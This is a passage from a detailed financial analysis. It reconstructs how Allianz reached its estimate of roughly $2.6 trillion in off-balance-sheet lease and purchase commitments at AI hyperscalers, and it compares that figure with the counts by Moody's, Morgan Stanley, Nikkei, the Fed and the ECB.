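A hyperscaler may also make promises that are neither leases nor purchases, such as paying a data center developer's lenders if the developer cannot, or putting more money into a joint venture later. Allianz's summary and the accounts by ACREDIA and Analist.nl mention neither kind. Allianz may already have included guarantees in the $2.6 trillion, so anyone who wants to add them should first check the full study, which ACREDIA links to from its release.

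Alphabet backs the credit of some data center companies it does not control. It has also given guarantees that help its future power suppliers buy equipment with long delivery times. Separately, its promises to fund companies of this kind grew from $1.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $21.9 billion at the end of June. Of this, $20.0 billion is for one private company, and Alphabet will owe the money only if that company meets operational and financial milestones through 2030.

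These promises are often on the balance sheet already, but for much less than the company might have to pay. Alphabet treats its credit backstops for data center companies as derivatives, which it values at market prices. Suppose Larkfield guarantees a $50 million loan, and another firm would take over the risk for $1 million. Larkfield would then record a liability of about $1 million, though it could lose $50 million. Adding the full $50 million to its debt would assume that the borrower is certain to fail and the lenders will recover nothing.

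Moody's now counts guarantees as a separate class. 杨 reports in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元* that Moody's put them at $137 billion for the five largest hyperscalers, out of about $2.8 trillion of commitments. That is about 5 percent, so leaving guarantees out would not change a count like Allianz's very much. The omission could matter more for a single firm such as Meta, whose guarantee on the Hyperion campus alone could cost it about $28 billion.

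## What adds up to $2.6 trillion, and at which firms?

The $2.6 trillion most likely consists of about $1.1 trillion of leases that have not started and about $1.5 trillion of orders for hardware, energy and other supplies. Five firms account for most of it, and Alphabet alone accounts for about a third. This breakdown relies on company filings and other analysts' counts because Allianz's statements conflict on which firms the total covers and how large it is.

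### Five firms or eight

ACREDIA attributes the rise in off-balance-sheet commitments, from $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion, to all eight firms in the study. Allianz Trade's German release suggests the same, since it says the eight firms increased their long-term debt while "their" off-balance-sheet commitments also rose. Analist.nl gives the same two amounts but names only Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

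The Dutch version could be a mistake, but Analist.nl names five companies for one figure and all eight further down, for the growth in long-term debt. Its writer was probably working from material that made the distinction. The two German-language releases mention the debt and the commitments close together, so whoever condensed the study could easily have carried the word "eight" over from the debt to the commitments.

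Both versions would be correct if Allianz studied eight firms but counted no commitments at Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX. That would be strange, because the total includes chip orders and Nvidia has large purchase commitments. The Morgan Stanley analysis that Axios describes includes Nvidia because of those commitments.

### Where "more than $1 trillion" may come from

On its web page about the study, Allianz says that the eight firms have signed "more than $1 trillion" of commitments. That description fits the leases alone better than the $2.6 trillion total, since Morgan Stanley's analysts and Reuters both counted about $1.1 trillion of leases not yet commenced.

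Allianz adds that most of the commitments are data-center leases and long-term computing or power agreements. If the total were $2.6 trillion, these would have to exceed $1.3 trillion, so computing and power agreements would need to add at least $200 billion to the leases. That is possible, but the description would then leave out chips and servers, which may be close to half of the total. It seems more likely that the count on the web page is narrower than the one in the releases.

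Allianz's figures for Meta offer another clue to whether it counted purchases as well as leases. It finds that Meta's debt burden roughly quadruples once the commitments are included, so they must equal about three times Meta's recognized debt. In July the Japanese newspaper Nikkei estimated Meta's off-balance-sheet debt at about $420 billion, nearly triple its recorded debt, in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*. That puts recorded debt at a little over $140 billion. If Allianz defines debt roughly as Nikkei does, Meta's $279 billion of leases would only triple the burden, so Allianz must have counted purchases as well. But if Allianz measures recognized debt more narrowly, at around $93 billion, the leases alone would quadruple the burden.

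### A reconstruction by firm

The table below is a reconstruction, not Allianz's own breakdown. It uses company accounts where they give a usable figure and otherwise press counts of the same commitments. All amounts are in billions of dollars, before discounting.

| Firm | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase and other commitments | Together | Date of the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 85 | 811 | 896 | 30 June 2026 |
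| Meta | 279 | About 140 | About 420 | Leases 30 June 2026, total 31 March 2026 |
| Oracle | Included in the total | Included in the total | More than 270 | 31 May 2026 |
| Amazon | Included in the total | Included in the total | About 200 | 31 December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Included in the total | Included in the total | About 510 | 31 March 2026 |
| Five firms | About 1,090 | About 1,210 | About 2,300 | Mixed |

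The Alphabet row comes directly from Alphabet's quarterly filing. Meta's total is Nikkei's estimate, and its purchases figure is that total minus the leases. Oracle's figure comes from *美国科技巨头AI“隐性债务”近3万亿美元* (陈, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the same firms. Amazon's figure is the commitments in its annual accounts minus bonds, leases already running and similar financing.

Microsoft's figure is the least reliable because it is calculated by subtraction. Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion at the five firms, using some estimates, before most of them had reported their second quarter. Subtracting Meta, Oracle, Amazon and the roughly $250 billion that 陈 gives for Alphabet leaves about $510 billion for Microsoft. This assumes that the Oracle and Alphabet figures come from Nikkei's count, which is unclear from the commentary. Amazon has also probably signed more contracts since December, which would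 make its figure too low and Microsoft's too high by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged.

The figures for the five firms add up to about $2.3 trillion, some $300 billion less than Allianz's total. Out-of-date figures could explain the whole gap if Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had added about 27 percent to their commitments since the dates in the table. That is plausible, because by Allianz's count the total grew by an average of about 46 percent a quarter.

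A count by Moody's supports the reading that Allianz's $2.6 trillion covers only five firms. According to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026), Moody's found that the same five firms keep about $2.8 trillion of leases, purchase commitments and guarantees off their balance sheets. Without the $137 billion of guarantees, that is about $2.66 trillion, which is enough to reach Allianz's total without Apple, Nvidia or SpaceX.

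The comparison cannot settle the matter, however. Alphabet publishes two totals for its purchase commitments, $707 billion and $811 billion, either of which an analyst could reasonably use. Morgan Stanley's $1.7 trillion of purchases covers the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom, which is not in Allianz's study. Subtracting the hyperscalers' share, which is implied by the Moody's total and Reuters' lease figure, leaves only about $130 billion for the two chipmakers. Using Alphabet's smaller figure would therefore free up $104 billion, almost enough to include Nvidia.

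The $2.6 trillion total probably covers five firms. It is safe to say that most of it belongs to the five hyperscalers, since even the partly outdated table attributes almost nine-tenths of that amount to them.

The firms' ranking depends on the type of contract. Alphabet holds about 8 percent of the five firms' leases that have not yet started, while Meta holds about a quarter. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold the remaining leases, worth about $725 billion. Alphabet has far more in purchase contracts than Meta, and its $811 billion is about half the total that Moody's count implies for all five firms. Counting only leases would make Alphabet look like one of the more cautious firms.

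### Alphabet's jump: new contracts or new disclosure?

In the most quoted comparison, made by Morgan Stanley and reported by Axios, Alphabet's purchase commitments were $707 billion in the latest quarter, up from $72.5 billion in all of 2025. Part of this nearly tenfold increase could come from a change in what Alphabet discloses.

At the end of 2025, the commitments note in Alphabet's accounts gave a figure only for content licenses, mainly for video, and it was $7.7 billion. By June 2026, the note also covered long-term supply and energy agreements, and the figure was $707.0 billion. Because the two figures cover different things, the 92-fold increase is a poor measure of how much Alphabet's commitments grew.

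Alphabet gives a wider total elsewhere in its filings, where it discusses its cash needs. This total also includes open purchase orders, and Alphabet reported it on both dates in similar terms. The end-of-2025 figures below come from Alphabet's annual report, and the later ones from its second-quarter filing.

| Alphabet's commitments, in billions of dollars | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
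| Figure in the commitments note | 7.7 | 707.0 |
| Wider total of purchase commitments | 149.1 | 811.0 |
| Part due within a year | 113.0 | 200.7 |
| Part due later | 36.1 | 610.3 |
| Leases not yet commenced | 58.5 | 85.2 |
| Guarantees and credit backstops, at their maximum | 22.6 | 51.4 |

The wider total rose 5.4-fold in six months. This is a better measure of the increase than the tenfold comparison, whose starting figure of $72.5 billion matches neither of Alphabet's totals for 2025. (It may leave out some of the short-term orders.)

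Most of the $662 billion increase looks like new contracts. Alphabet signed much of it in a single quarter. Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), a news item based on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the total close to $500 billion higher than three months earlier. At the end of 2025, three-quarters of the money was due within a year, as one would expect of ordinary server orders. By June, three-quarters was due after more than a year, and that portion had grown 17-fold. The payment dates would not have moved back like this if Alphabet had only begun to describe its existing orders more fully.

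Alphabet's increase may be somewhat overstated. At the end of 2025, the company said that for certain agreements it counted only the part it could not cancel, or the minimum fee for cancelling. The June filing no longer says this, so Alphabet may now count the full value of those agreements. But the $707 billion consists of "fixed or guaranteed" amounts, so the effect on most of the total should be small.

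Alphabet had an obvious reason to reserve its suppliers' future output. On its second-quarter earnings call, management said the company was still "supply constrained", meaning it could not get enough computing capacity to meet demand (Statementdog, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

The commitments also add less to Alphabet's spending than they appear to. Shopifreaks reports that the company plans capital expenditures of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. At that rate, $811 billion is about four years of spending, and Alphabet expects to have generally fulfilled the supply agreements by 2030. Investors already expected Alphabet to spend much of the money on servers and data centers, so adding the commitments to a forecast of capital expenditures would count many of the same servers twice. However, Alphabet has now promised the money to particular suppliers, which makes the spending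 harder to cut.

Alphabet's total depends heavily on which items are counted. The $707 billion and the leases that have not yet started come to $792 billion. Adding the shorter orders, the $5.8 billion short-term lease, and the guarantees and backstops at their maximum brings the total to about $953 billion. Alphabet has also agreed to provide an estimated $24.1 billion of further backstops once it settles the terms with data center providers. With those and the $20 billion of conditional funding for a private company, the total reaches almost $1 trillion, nearly the figure that Allianz's web page gives for all eight firms.

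### The rest of the rise from $573 billion

Commitments rose about 4.5-fold in a year, from $573 billion to $2.6 trillion, an increase of roughly $2 trillion. Alphabet's purchases account for about a third of that increase, if its wider total was no higher in mid-2025 than at the end of that year.

Leases account for another large part. Moody's counted $231 billion of leases that had not yet started at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2024, and $662 billion a year later. The mid-2025 figure was probably between the two, which would make the increase to $1.09 trillion by mid-2026 between about $430 billion and $860 billion. Alphabet's rose from $23.9 billion to $85.2 billion over the same year, a small part of the total.

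The remaining $500 billion to $940 billion must be mostly purchase commitments at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, plus whatever Allianz counted at the other three firms. Even without Alphabet's purchases, the increase would have been well over $1 trillion.

The starting figure of $573 billion may be too low. If Allianz took purchase commitments from the notes to the accounts on both dates, it would have missed most of Alphabet's orders in mid-2025, because the note probably covered only content licenses then, as it did in December. If the missing orders were as large as they were at the end of 2025, they came to about $141 billion. Adding them raises the starting figure to $714 billion and lowers the increase from 4.5-fold to 3.6-fold. Other firms may also have widened their disclosures as the sums became material. The commitments have grown very fast, but the growth rate is less reliable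 than the latest total.

### What adding the firms together distorts

The sums in the filings are undiscounted and add up to roughly Allianz's total, so Allianz most likely did not discount either. Discounting would reduce the leases much more than the purchases, because the purchases are due sooner. Suppose Alphabet pays the $201 billion due within a year and then spreads the other $610 billion evenly until the end of 2030. At a discount rate of 5 percent, its $811 billion is worth about $730 billion today, 10 percent less. The 15-year lease in the earlier example lost 31 percent. If discounting reduced all the leases by 31 percent and all the purchases by 10 percent, the $2.6 trillion total would fall to about $2.1 trillion.

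A contract can also fit in either column. In January 2026 Alphabet signed a power purchase agreement that it expects to account for as a lease, with payments of $9.9 billion between 2027 and 2047. If the project fails to meet certain conditions, Alphabet would instead make a one-time payment of about $3.5 billion and take over the power plant. An analyst could list this contract under electricity or under leases, at either amount, and must avoid counting it twice.

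Reporting dates matter more than usual because commitments are growing so quickly. Oracle closes its books at the end of May, Alphabet at the end of June and Nvidia in late July, so no single date fits all eight firms. Alphabet's commitments grew by an average of about $5.5 billion a day in the second quarter. At that pace, accounts closed a month earlier would have missed some $165 billion. Old figures also remain in use. In September, 陈 still gave about $250 billion for Alphabet, two months after the company had reported $811 billion of purchase commitments alone.

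Firms in the study also buy from one another. As in the earlier example of Microsoft and Nvidia, a sum over all eight includes both a hyperscaler's chip order and the memory order that Nvidia places to fill it, although the group owes only the memory order to an outsider. This overlap is hard to measure from the filings. For example, Alphabet does not name the suppliers behind the $707 billion in its commitments note, or the landlord for the $5.8 billion short-term lease in its lease note.

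The $2.6 trillion seems more likely to cover the five hyperscalers than all eight firms, which include Nvidia. If it covers five, Nvidia is an outside supplier, and only the hyperscalers' orders for its chips enter the sum. Double counting is then a minor problem, limited to whatever the hyperscalers have promised one another. If it covers eight, every order that a hyperscaler has placed with Nvidia is a debt within the group, so the eight firms owe the rest of the world less than $2.6 trillion.

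## How does the debt burden come out nearly 150 percent higher?

The debt burden comes out nearly 150 percent higher because the added commitments equal almost one and a half times reported debt. Allianz most likely counted only leases in those commitments, not the $2.6 trillion that the press releases mention alongside the percentage.

The 150 percent seems to refer to the roughly $1.09 trillion of leases not yet commenced, rather than to the $2.6 trillion. If so, the firms' reported debt is about $730 billion, close to the $770 billion or so that Morgan Stanley's analysts, according to Axios, count in debt and lease obligations on the balance sheets of their seven firms. If $2.6 trillion were 150 percent of reported debt, the firms would owe about $1.73 trillion. This check is rough, because Morgan Stanley's list includes Broadcom and leaves out Apple and SpaceX, and because it assumes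 that Allianz pooled the firms before calculating the percentage.

### Leases or all commitments?

Allianz gives the percentage twice in its summary, once for "off-balance-sheet debt" and once, in its test of credit spreads, for "recognizing leases". The simplest explanation is that both come from the same calculation, and that "recognizing leases" describes more exactly what it included.

The sentence about leases seems the better guide to the calculation because it describes a particular test. ACREDIA's release suggests instead that the increase comes from counting all $2.6 trillion of commitments. It gives that total just before saying that the burden rises by almost 150 percent when the commitments are included in full. But the release condenses a longer study, and it may already have attributed five firms' commitments to eight.

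Allianz could also have used "leases" loosely to mean everything off the balance sheet. The wording allows either reading, so choosing between them requires the companies' debt figures.

### Two kinds of average

A simple average adds up the firms' percentages and divides by the number of firms. A pooled percentage divides the firms' total commitments by their total debt. This is the same as averaging the percentages weighted by each firm's debt, so a firm that owes little hardly affects the result.

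The two can differ enormously, as with these three invented firms:

| Firm | Reported debt | Commitments | Increase in burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | $10 billion | $50 billion | 500% |
| Brennan | $90 billion | $90 billion | 100% |
| Calder | $400 billion | $60 billion | 15% |
| Simple average | | | 205% |
| Pooled | $500 billion | $200 billion | 40% |

Both results are correct. The simple average describes what happens to a typical firm, though here most of that average comes from Ashby. The pooled percentage describes what happens to an investor who holds the three firms' debt in proportion to what they owe.

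Suppose Ashby borrows another $10 billion. Its own percentage halves to 250 percent, which lowers the simple average from 205 to 122 percent, even though Ashby owes more than before and has cancelled nothing. The pooled figure falls only from 40 to 39 percent.

Allianz may have used a third method, comparing the panel's average leverage before and after adding the commitments. Its credit models use leverage, which normally means debt as a share of the value of a firm's assets. If the average rose from 2 to 5 percent, for example, that would also be an increase of 150 percent. This method gives the most weight to the firms with the highest leverage.

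### The pooled percentages

Other analysts' totals can be used to test the pooled method. *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026), a fact check of Nikkei's count, provides one set, using the five hyperscalers' filings from before the June quarter. The Federal Reserve's November stability report, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), provides another and covers the same seven firms as Morgan Stanley.

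| Figures | What counts as reported debt | Amount | Increase, leases alone | Increase, all commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leung, five firms | Bonds, loans and other borrowings | $430 billion | 191% | 384% |
| Morgan Stanley, seven firms | Debt and lease obligations | $770 billion | 143% | 364% |
| Federal Reserve, seven firms | On-balance-sheet debt | More than $800 billion | Roughly 125% | Roughly 375% |
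| Nikkei, five firms | All liabilities | $1,350 billion | 61% | 122% |

The Morgan Stanley figures with only leases included come closest, at 143 percent, which could fairly be called "nearly 150". That calculation uses leases from five firms but debt from seven, so leaving out Nvidia's and Broadcom's debt would raise the percentage somewhat. The Fed gives all its amounts as lower limits ("more than"), so the percentages based on them are imprecise.

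Counting all commitments gives more than 360 percent unless the base is total liabilities. Nikkei used that base to get the 122 percent in the Tom's Hardware headline. Leung objects that total liabilities include unpaid bills, taxes, wages and customer prepayments, and that less than a third of the $1.35 trillion is borrowing. He is right that this is a poor measure of debt. Allianz could still have used it, but Microsoft's accounts make that very unlikely.

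### What the quadrupling at Microsoft and Meta shows

Allianz says that the debt burdens of Microsoft and Meta each roughly quadruple, which means the added commitments are about three times each firm's reported debt. Both firms' accounts are detailed enough to test which commitments and which measure of debt produce that result.

At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $40.3 billion of long-term debt, including the part due within a year, and $316 billion of total liabilities. If Allianz had counted all liabilities as debt, Microsoft would need about $948 billion of commitments to quadruple its burden. Leung finds $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet started as of March, and $142.1 billion of purchase and construction commitments as of the previous June. Together these come to about $339 billion, just enough to double the burden.

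(The $339 billion is also well below the $510 billion that subtracting the other firms from Nikkei's total appeared to leave for Microsoft. The subtraction used too low a figure for Alphabet. With Microsoft corrected, the five firms' commitments come to about $2.14 trillion instead of $2.3 trillion, though Microsoft's purchases are more than a year out of date.)

In June 2025, Microsoft's balance sheet already included $46.2 billion of finance lease liabilities and $22.9 billion of operating lease liabilities. The table adds these to Microsoft's mid-2026 debt in stages.

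| Microsoft's reported debt | Amount | Burden after adding leases alone | Burden after adding all commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term debt | $40.3 billion | 5.9 times | 9.4 times |
| With finance leases | $86.5 billion | 3.3 times | 4.9 times |
| With finance and operating leases | $109.3 billion | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| All liabilities | $316.0 billion | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |

Microsoft's figures alone would not show whether the study counted all commitments or only leases. Counting all commitments quadruples the burden if reported debt includes every lease already running. Counting only leases also quadruples it if reported debt is about $66 billion, which is between the figures in the first two rows.

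Meta's accounts fit a count of leases alone better than one that includes other commitments. Meta (2026) reported long-term debt of $83.66 billion at the end of June, and adding the $279 billion of leases that had not begun by then would raise its burden to 4.3 times that amount. Also adding the $237.67 billion of other commitments that Meta disclosed for March would raise the burden to 7.2 times the long-term debt. For the multiple to be four with both included, reported debt would have to be about $172 billion, more than twice the long-term debt.

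Adding all of Meta's commitments in March to its reported debt would quadruple its burden if that debt were the $140 billion Nikkei used. But Nikkei's total for the five firms includes all their liabilities, so Meta's $140 billion presumably does too. Using total liabilities as the base fits Allianz's figure for Meta but is far off for Microsoft. A base slightly wider than long-term debt fits both firms if Allianz added only leases.

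### The simple average by firm

If the 150 percent is a simple average over eight firms, their percentages add up to almost 1,200. Microsoft and Meta contribute about 300 each, which leaves an average of about 100 percent for the other six. If Allianz averaged only the five hyperscalers, the three besides Microsoft and Meta would average about 50 percent.

Oracle makes the five-firm version hard to believe. Stratos Research puts Oracle's total debt at more than $130 billion, though this figure is less reliable than one from a filing. Based on Leung's lease total minus the other four firms' share, and on Nikkei's total for Oracle, Oracle's leases not yet commenced must be between about $250 billion and $273 billion. Those leases raise its burden by about 200 percent. Oracle, Microsoft and Meta together would then exceed the 750 points available to all five firms, even without Alphabet and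 Amazon.

A full calculation requires mid-2026 debt for every firm. For Alphabet and Amazon, the table below uses the remainder of Leung's $430 billion after subtracting the other three firms' debt. This is approximate because Leung's total predates the June quarter, and the remainder is too small if Meta borrowed in the meantime. Advisor Perspectives' *Hidden Debt* (2026) lists Amazon's commitments as $106 billion of leases and $104 billion of purchases.

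| Firm | Borrowings | Increase, leases alone | Increase, all commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $40.3 billion | 488% | 841% |
| Meta | $83.7 billion | 333% | 618% |
| Oracle | More than $130 billion | About 200% | About 210% |
| Alphabet and Amazon together | About $176 billion | About 109% | About 628% |
| Simple average of the five | | About 248% | About 585% |
| Simple average of all eight, with zero for Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX | | About 155% | About 366% |

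The averages use the same percentage for Alphabet and Amazon. That is certainly wrong when all commitments are counted, because Alphabet has signed far more than Amazon. But the eight-firm average for all commitments stays at about 350 percent or higher however the $176 billion is divided between the two. For leases alone, the division hardly affects the average.

So the simple average also comes close to 150 percent if Allianz counted only leases and included all eight firms. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation gives Microsoft 488 percent, while Allianz's own statement implies about 300. Using 300 percent for both Microsoft and Meta lowers the eight-firm average to about 127 percent, which some leases at Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX could raise back toward 150.

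The pooled and simple averages and Meta's quadrupling are fairly strong evidence that the increase counts only leases. This is still an inference, and it does not establish which average Allianz used. If it is right, the headline increase of nearly 150 percent leaves out part of the headline $2.6 trillion. Adding the full amount to Morgan Stanley's $770 billion would raise the burden by nearly 340 percent.

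### Existing leases, discounting and cash

Including leases already on the balance sheet makes reported debt larger and the percentage increase smaller. At Microsoft, it reduces the effect of new leases from 488 to 180 percent. This is also more consistent if the aim is to treat leases as debt, because otherwise a lease would count as debt before the landlord hands over the building but not afterwards.

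Discounting lowers the percentage too. If it shrank every lease by 31 percent, as it did the 15-year lease in the earlier example, the 143 percent based on Morgan Stanley's figures would fall to 99 percent, and the 191 percent based on Leung's would fall to 132 percent.

The discount on Microsoft's own finance leases was smaller. In June 2025 they totaled $60.5 billion before discounting and $46.2 billion after, a reduction of 24 percent. Applying that reduction to Leung's figures gives 146 percent, which is also "nearly 150". Allianz could therefore have reached almost the same result by comparing undiscounted leases with a wide measure of debt or discounted leases with a narrow one.

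The undiscounted version compares simple totals of future rent with present values, so part of the apparent increase in the burden is interest the tenant has not yet incurred.

Allianz almost certainly did not subtract cash from debt. In June, Microsoft had $76.8 billion of cash and short-term investments and $40.3 billion of debt, while Meta had $90.26 billion and $83.66 billion. Both companies had negative net debt, and a percentage increase from a negative number has no useful meaning. If Meta had spent another $7.6 billion by the end of June, its net debt would have been $1 billion, and its new leases would have equaled 27,900 percent of that.

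Cash still matters to a lender, even if it makes this percentage useless. A firm with more cash than debt could repay its bonds and still have money for rent. But not all of the cash is free to use. Microsoft's short-term investments include $3.8 billion restricted under an agreement with a supplier.

### Why little debt produces large percentages

An ordinary contract can increase a firm's debt burden by a huge percentage if the firm has almost no debt. Allianz puts the lowest leverage in its panel at 0.2 percent. A firm with that leverage and $1 trillion in assets owes $2 billion. A $10 billion lease would raise its burden by 500 percent, although the rent equals only 1 percent of its assets.

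Alphabet's figures show how much the percentage depends on a company's existing debt. Its long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion at the end of 2024 to $46.5 billion a year later, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of 2025, it had signed $58.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, equal to 126 percent of its debt. The same leases would have equaled 537 percent of its debt a year earlier. The added borrowing lowered the percentage but did not reduce the rent Alphabet owes.

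Microsoft, by contrast, issued no new debt in the year to June 2026 and repaid $3 billion, while spending $115.9 billion on property and equipment. Its leases as a percentage of debt are therefore more than twice Oracle's, although rating agencies consider Oracle by far the riskier borrower. Microsoft's operations generated $182.9 billion of cash that year, so about 13 months of operating cash flow would cover all $196.6 billion of its leases that have not yet started.

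## Why do other counts range from $1.65 trillion to more than $4 trillion?

The totals differ mainly because they draw on accounts from different quarters. The firms were signing contracts so fast that using accounts from one quarter later could raise a count by about $1 trillion. The choice of firms matters less, and the treatment of guarantees matters even less. Allianz's $2.6 trillion nearly matches the September count by Moody's, and adding guarantees and two chipmakers to Allianz's total brings it close to the Federal Reserve's figure. The total from the European Central Bank (ECB) is harder to explain.

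| Count, with month of publication in 2026 | Date of data | Firms | Contracts counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, July | Mostly March | Five hyperscalers | Data-center leases, chips and servers | $1.65 trillion |
| The Wall Street Journal, August | By August | Nine | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $3 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, August | Latest quarter | Five hyperscalers for leases; also Nvidia and Broadcom for purchases | Leases ($1.1 trillion), purchases ($1.7 trillion), guarantees and other support | Over $3.1 trillion |
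| Allianz, September | Probably June | Probably the five hyperscalers | Leases and purchases; guarantees unclear | About $2.6 trillion |
| Moody's, September | Probably June | Five hyperscalers | Leases, purchases and guarantees | About $2.8 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, November | June | Five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
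| ECB, November | June | The Fed's seven firms and Anthropic | "Total off-balance-sheet commitments" | Over $4 trillion |

### What each count includes

Nikkei's count is the narrowest. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* says the total grew eightfold in about four years, largely because of leases, graphics chips and servers. It does not mention guarantees.

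Moody's gives the clearest breakdown. The table shows the amounts that 杨 reports, in billions of dollars. The current lease figure is the $2.8 trillion total minus the other two items, and it matches the $1.09 trillion that Reuters counted.

| Moody's count of the five hyperscalers | 2025 | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | 662 | About 1,090 |
| Purchase commitments | 528 | 1,570 |
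| Guarantees | 51 | 137 |
| Total | 1,241 | About 2,800 |

Moody's seems to count guarantees at the maximum the firms could have to pay. At the end of 2025, Alphabet's guarantees and credit backstops had a maximum of $22.6 billion, and Meta's guarantee on the Hyperion campus started at about $28 billion. Together they almost exactly match the $51 billion in the table. The firms will probably pay far less, and Moody's says that not every commitment will lead to a cash payment.

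Morgan Stanley's $3.1 trillion total also includes guarantees. 财联社's *摩根士丹利：五大云巨头与英伟达等AI相关表外承诺超过3.1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news flash, describes the total as guarantees, leases and other financial support for other companies' AI infrastructure. That description makes the total sound more like aid to weaker firms than it is, because more than half is purchase commitments, many of them orders for the buyer's own servers. Subtracting the leases and purchases leaves about $300 billion for guarantees and other support.

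The Fed first examined these commitments in detail in "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", a new section of its *Financial Stability Report*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* that the total consists of more than $1 trillion in leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called the total a "potential maximum nominal value". "Nominal" means that the Fed has not discounted the payments, and "maximum" suggests that it counts each guarantee as if the firm had to pay in full.

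The Fed must be using "take-or-pay" broadly. Moody's found purchases and guarantees totaling only $1.71 trillion at the five hyperscalers, so the Fed almost certainly had to include most of their long-term hardware orders to pass $2 trillion with just two more firms. EconoTimes calls the same category "guarantees and contract commitments", probably a better description.

The ECB's estimate appears in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which also has a box on AI borrowing, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB drew on the companies' own filings and that it and the Fed used different methods. He does not break down the $4 trillion by type of contract or say whether it includes guarantees.

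### One quarter added about $1 trillion

Counts of the same five firms vary widely with the date of their data. Without guarantees, Moody's total for 2025 is $1.19 trillion. Nikkei's total, mostly from March 2026 data, is $1.65 trillion, and Moody's September total is about $2.66 trillion. The commitments therefore rose by about $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $1 trillion in the second.

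Alphabet accounts for about half of the second-quarter increase, since its purchase commitments grew by close to $500 billion. Nikkei published its count in July, before Alphabet had reported those figures. The $1.65 trillion total was reasonable at the time, but it is now out of date because it predates the largest known jump in the firms' commitments.

Morgan Stanley's own totals also differ. Nine days after news of its $3.1 trillion total, 赵 reported in *AI资本局* that the bank had counted $1.3 trillion. The smaller total covered the five hyperscalers and Nvidia but not Broadcom, and much of the data was from around the turn of the year. For instance, its $59 billion of leases for Alphabet matches what the company disclosed for December 2025. Meta's leases were $104 billion in that count but had reached $279 billion by the end of June.

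Allianz's figure is also becoming outdated. By November, the five hyperscalers were reporting about $1.3 trillion of leases not yet commenced, about $210 billion more than in the mid-2026 counts (Sean 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*). Updating the lease figure alone would raise Moody's total to about $3 trillion, without counting any new purchase contracts.

### How much depends on estimates

Analysts have to estimate some commitments because not every firm publishes a full figure every quarter. They can reuse the last annual figure, which will be too low if the firm has signed more contracts since, or they can guess how much the commitments have grown.

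Nikkei used some estimates, but they probably did not distort its total much. By March, Microsoft had about $339 billion of commitments (using its purchase figure from the previous June), Amazon about $200 billion, Meta about $420 billion and Oracle more than $270 billion. Alphabet had a little over $310 billion of purchase commitments and probably about $70 billion of leases. These add up to roughly $1.6 trillion, though this check is only partly independent because the Meta figure is Nikkei's own and the Oracle figure may be.

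A larger problem is that the firms define purchase commitments differently. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon still counted them differently in their filings for the end of September. Agreements to rent computing capacity are one source of inconsistency. In the older Morgan Stanley count, Nvidia disclosed $27 billion of cloud service agreements and Oracle $10 billion of capacity agreements, while Meta included its own in a $131 billion total for contractual commitments without giving a separate figure. An analyst could therefore exclude capacity agreements for Nvidia and Oracle, but not for Meta.

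### What the chipmakers add

Nvidia's purchase commitments made little difference to the counts at the start of the year. Morgan Stanley found more than $640 billion of purchase commitments at six firms, including Nvidia, and Moody's found $528 billion at the five hyperscalers. If the two counts used similar definitions, the difference suggests that Nvidia had at least $112 billion.

The amount may be much larger now. On 27 August, after Nvidia reported its quarterly results, a headline on the Chinese site that carries 杨's account put the company's off-balance-sheet commitments at $530 billion. Morgan Stanley published its count two days earlier, so it probably used Nvidia's accounts for the quarter ending in April. The $530 billion may include guarantees and promised investments as well as purchases.

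A count limited to hyperscalers would miss a kind of guarantee that chipmakers give. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's report, *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (2026), chipmakers often guarantee the value of chips that other firms have pledged as collateral for a loan. Suppose Larkfield, the firm in the earlier examples, borrows $80 million to buy chips, and the chipmaker promises the lender that the chips will be worth at least $30 million in three years. If Larkfield defaults and the chips sell for $22 million, the chipmaker pays $8 million. A count of maximum values includes the whole $30 million from the day the chipmaker signs.

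Including more firms does not necessarily raise the total much. The Wall Street Journal included nine firms and Morgan Stanley seven, yet both totals were a little over $3 trillion. That would make sense if the five hyperscalers hold about nine-tenths of the commitments, though the two counts may also define commitments differently.

### From Allianz's total to Moody's and the Fed's

Allianz's total is consistent with the other counts if it covers leases and purchases at the five hyperscalers. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

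| Step | Added | Running total | Count it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz's leases and purchases at the five hyperscalers | | 2,600 | Allianz |
| Rounding or a wider definition of purchases | 60 | 2,660 | Moody's without guarantees |
| The five hyperscalers' guarantees | 140 | 2,800 | Moody's |
| Nvidia's and Broadcom's purchases | 130 | 2,930 | |
| Nvidia's and Broadcom's guarantees and other support | 170 | 3,100 | Morgan Stanley and the Fed |

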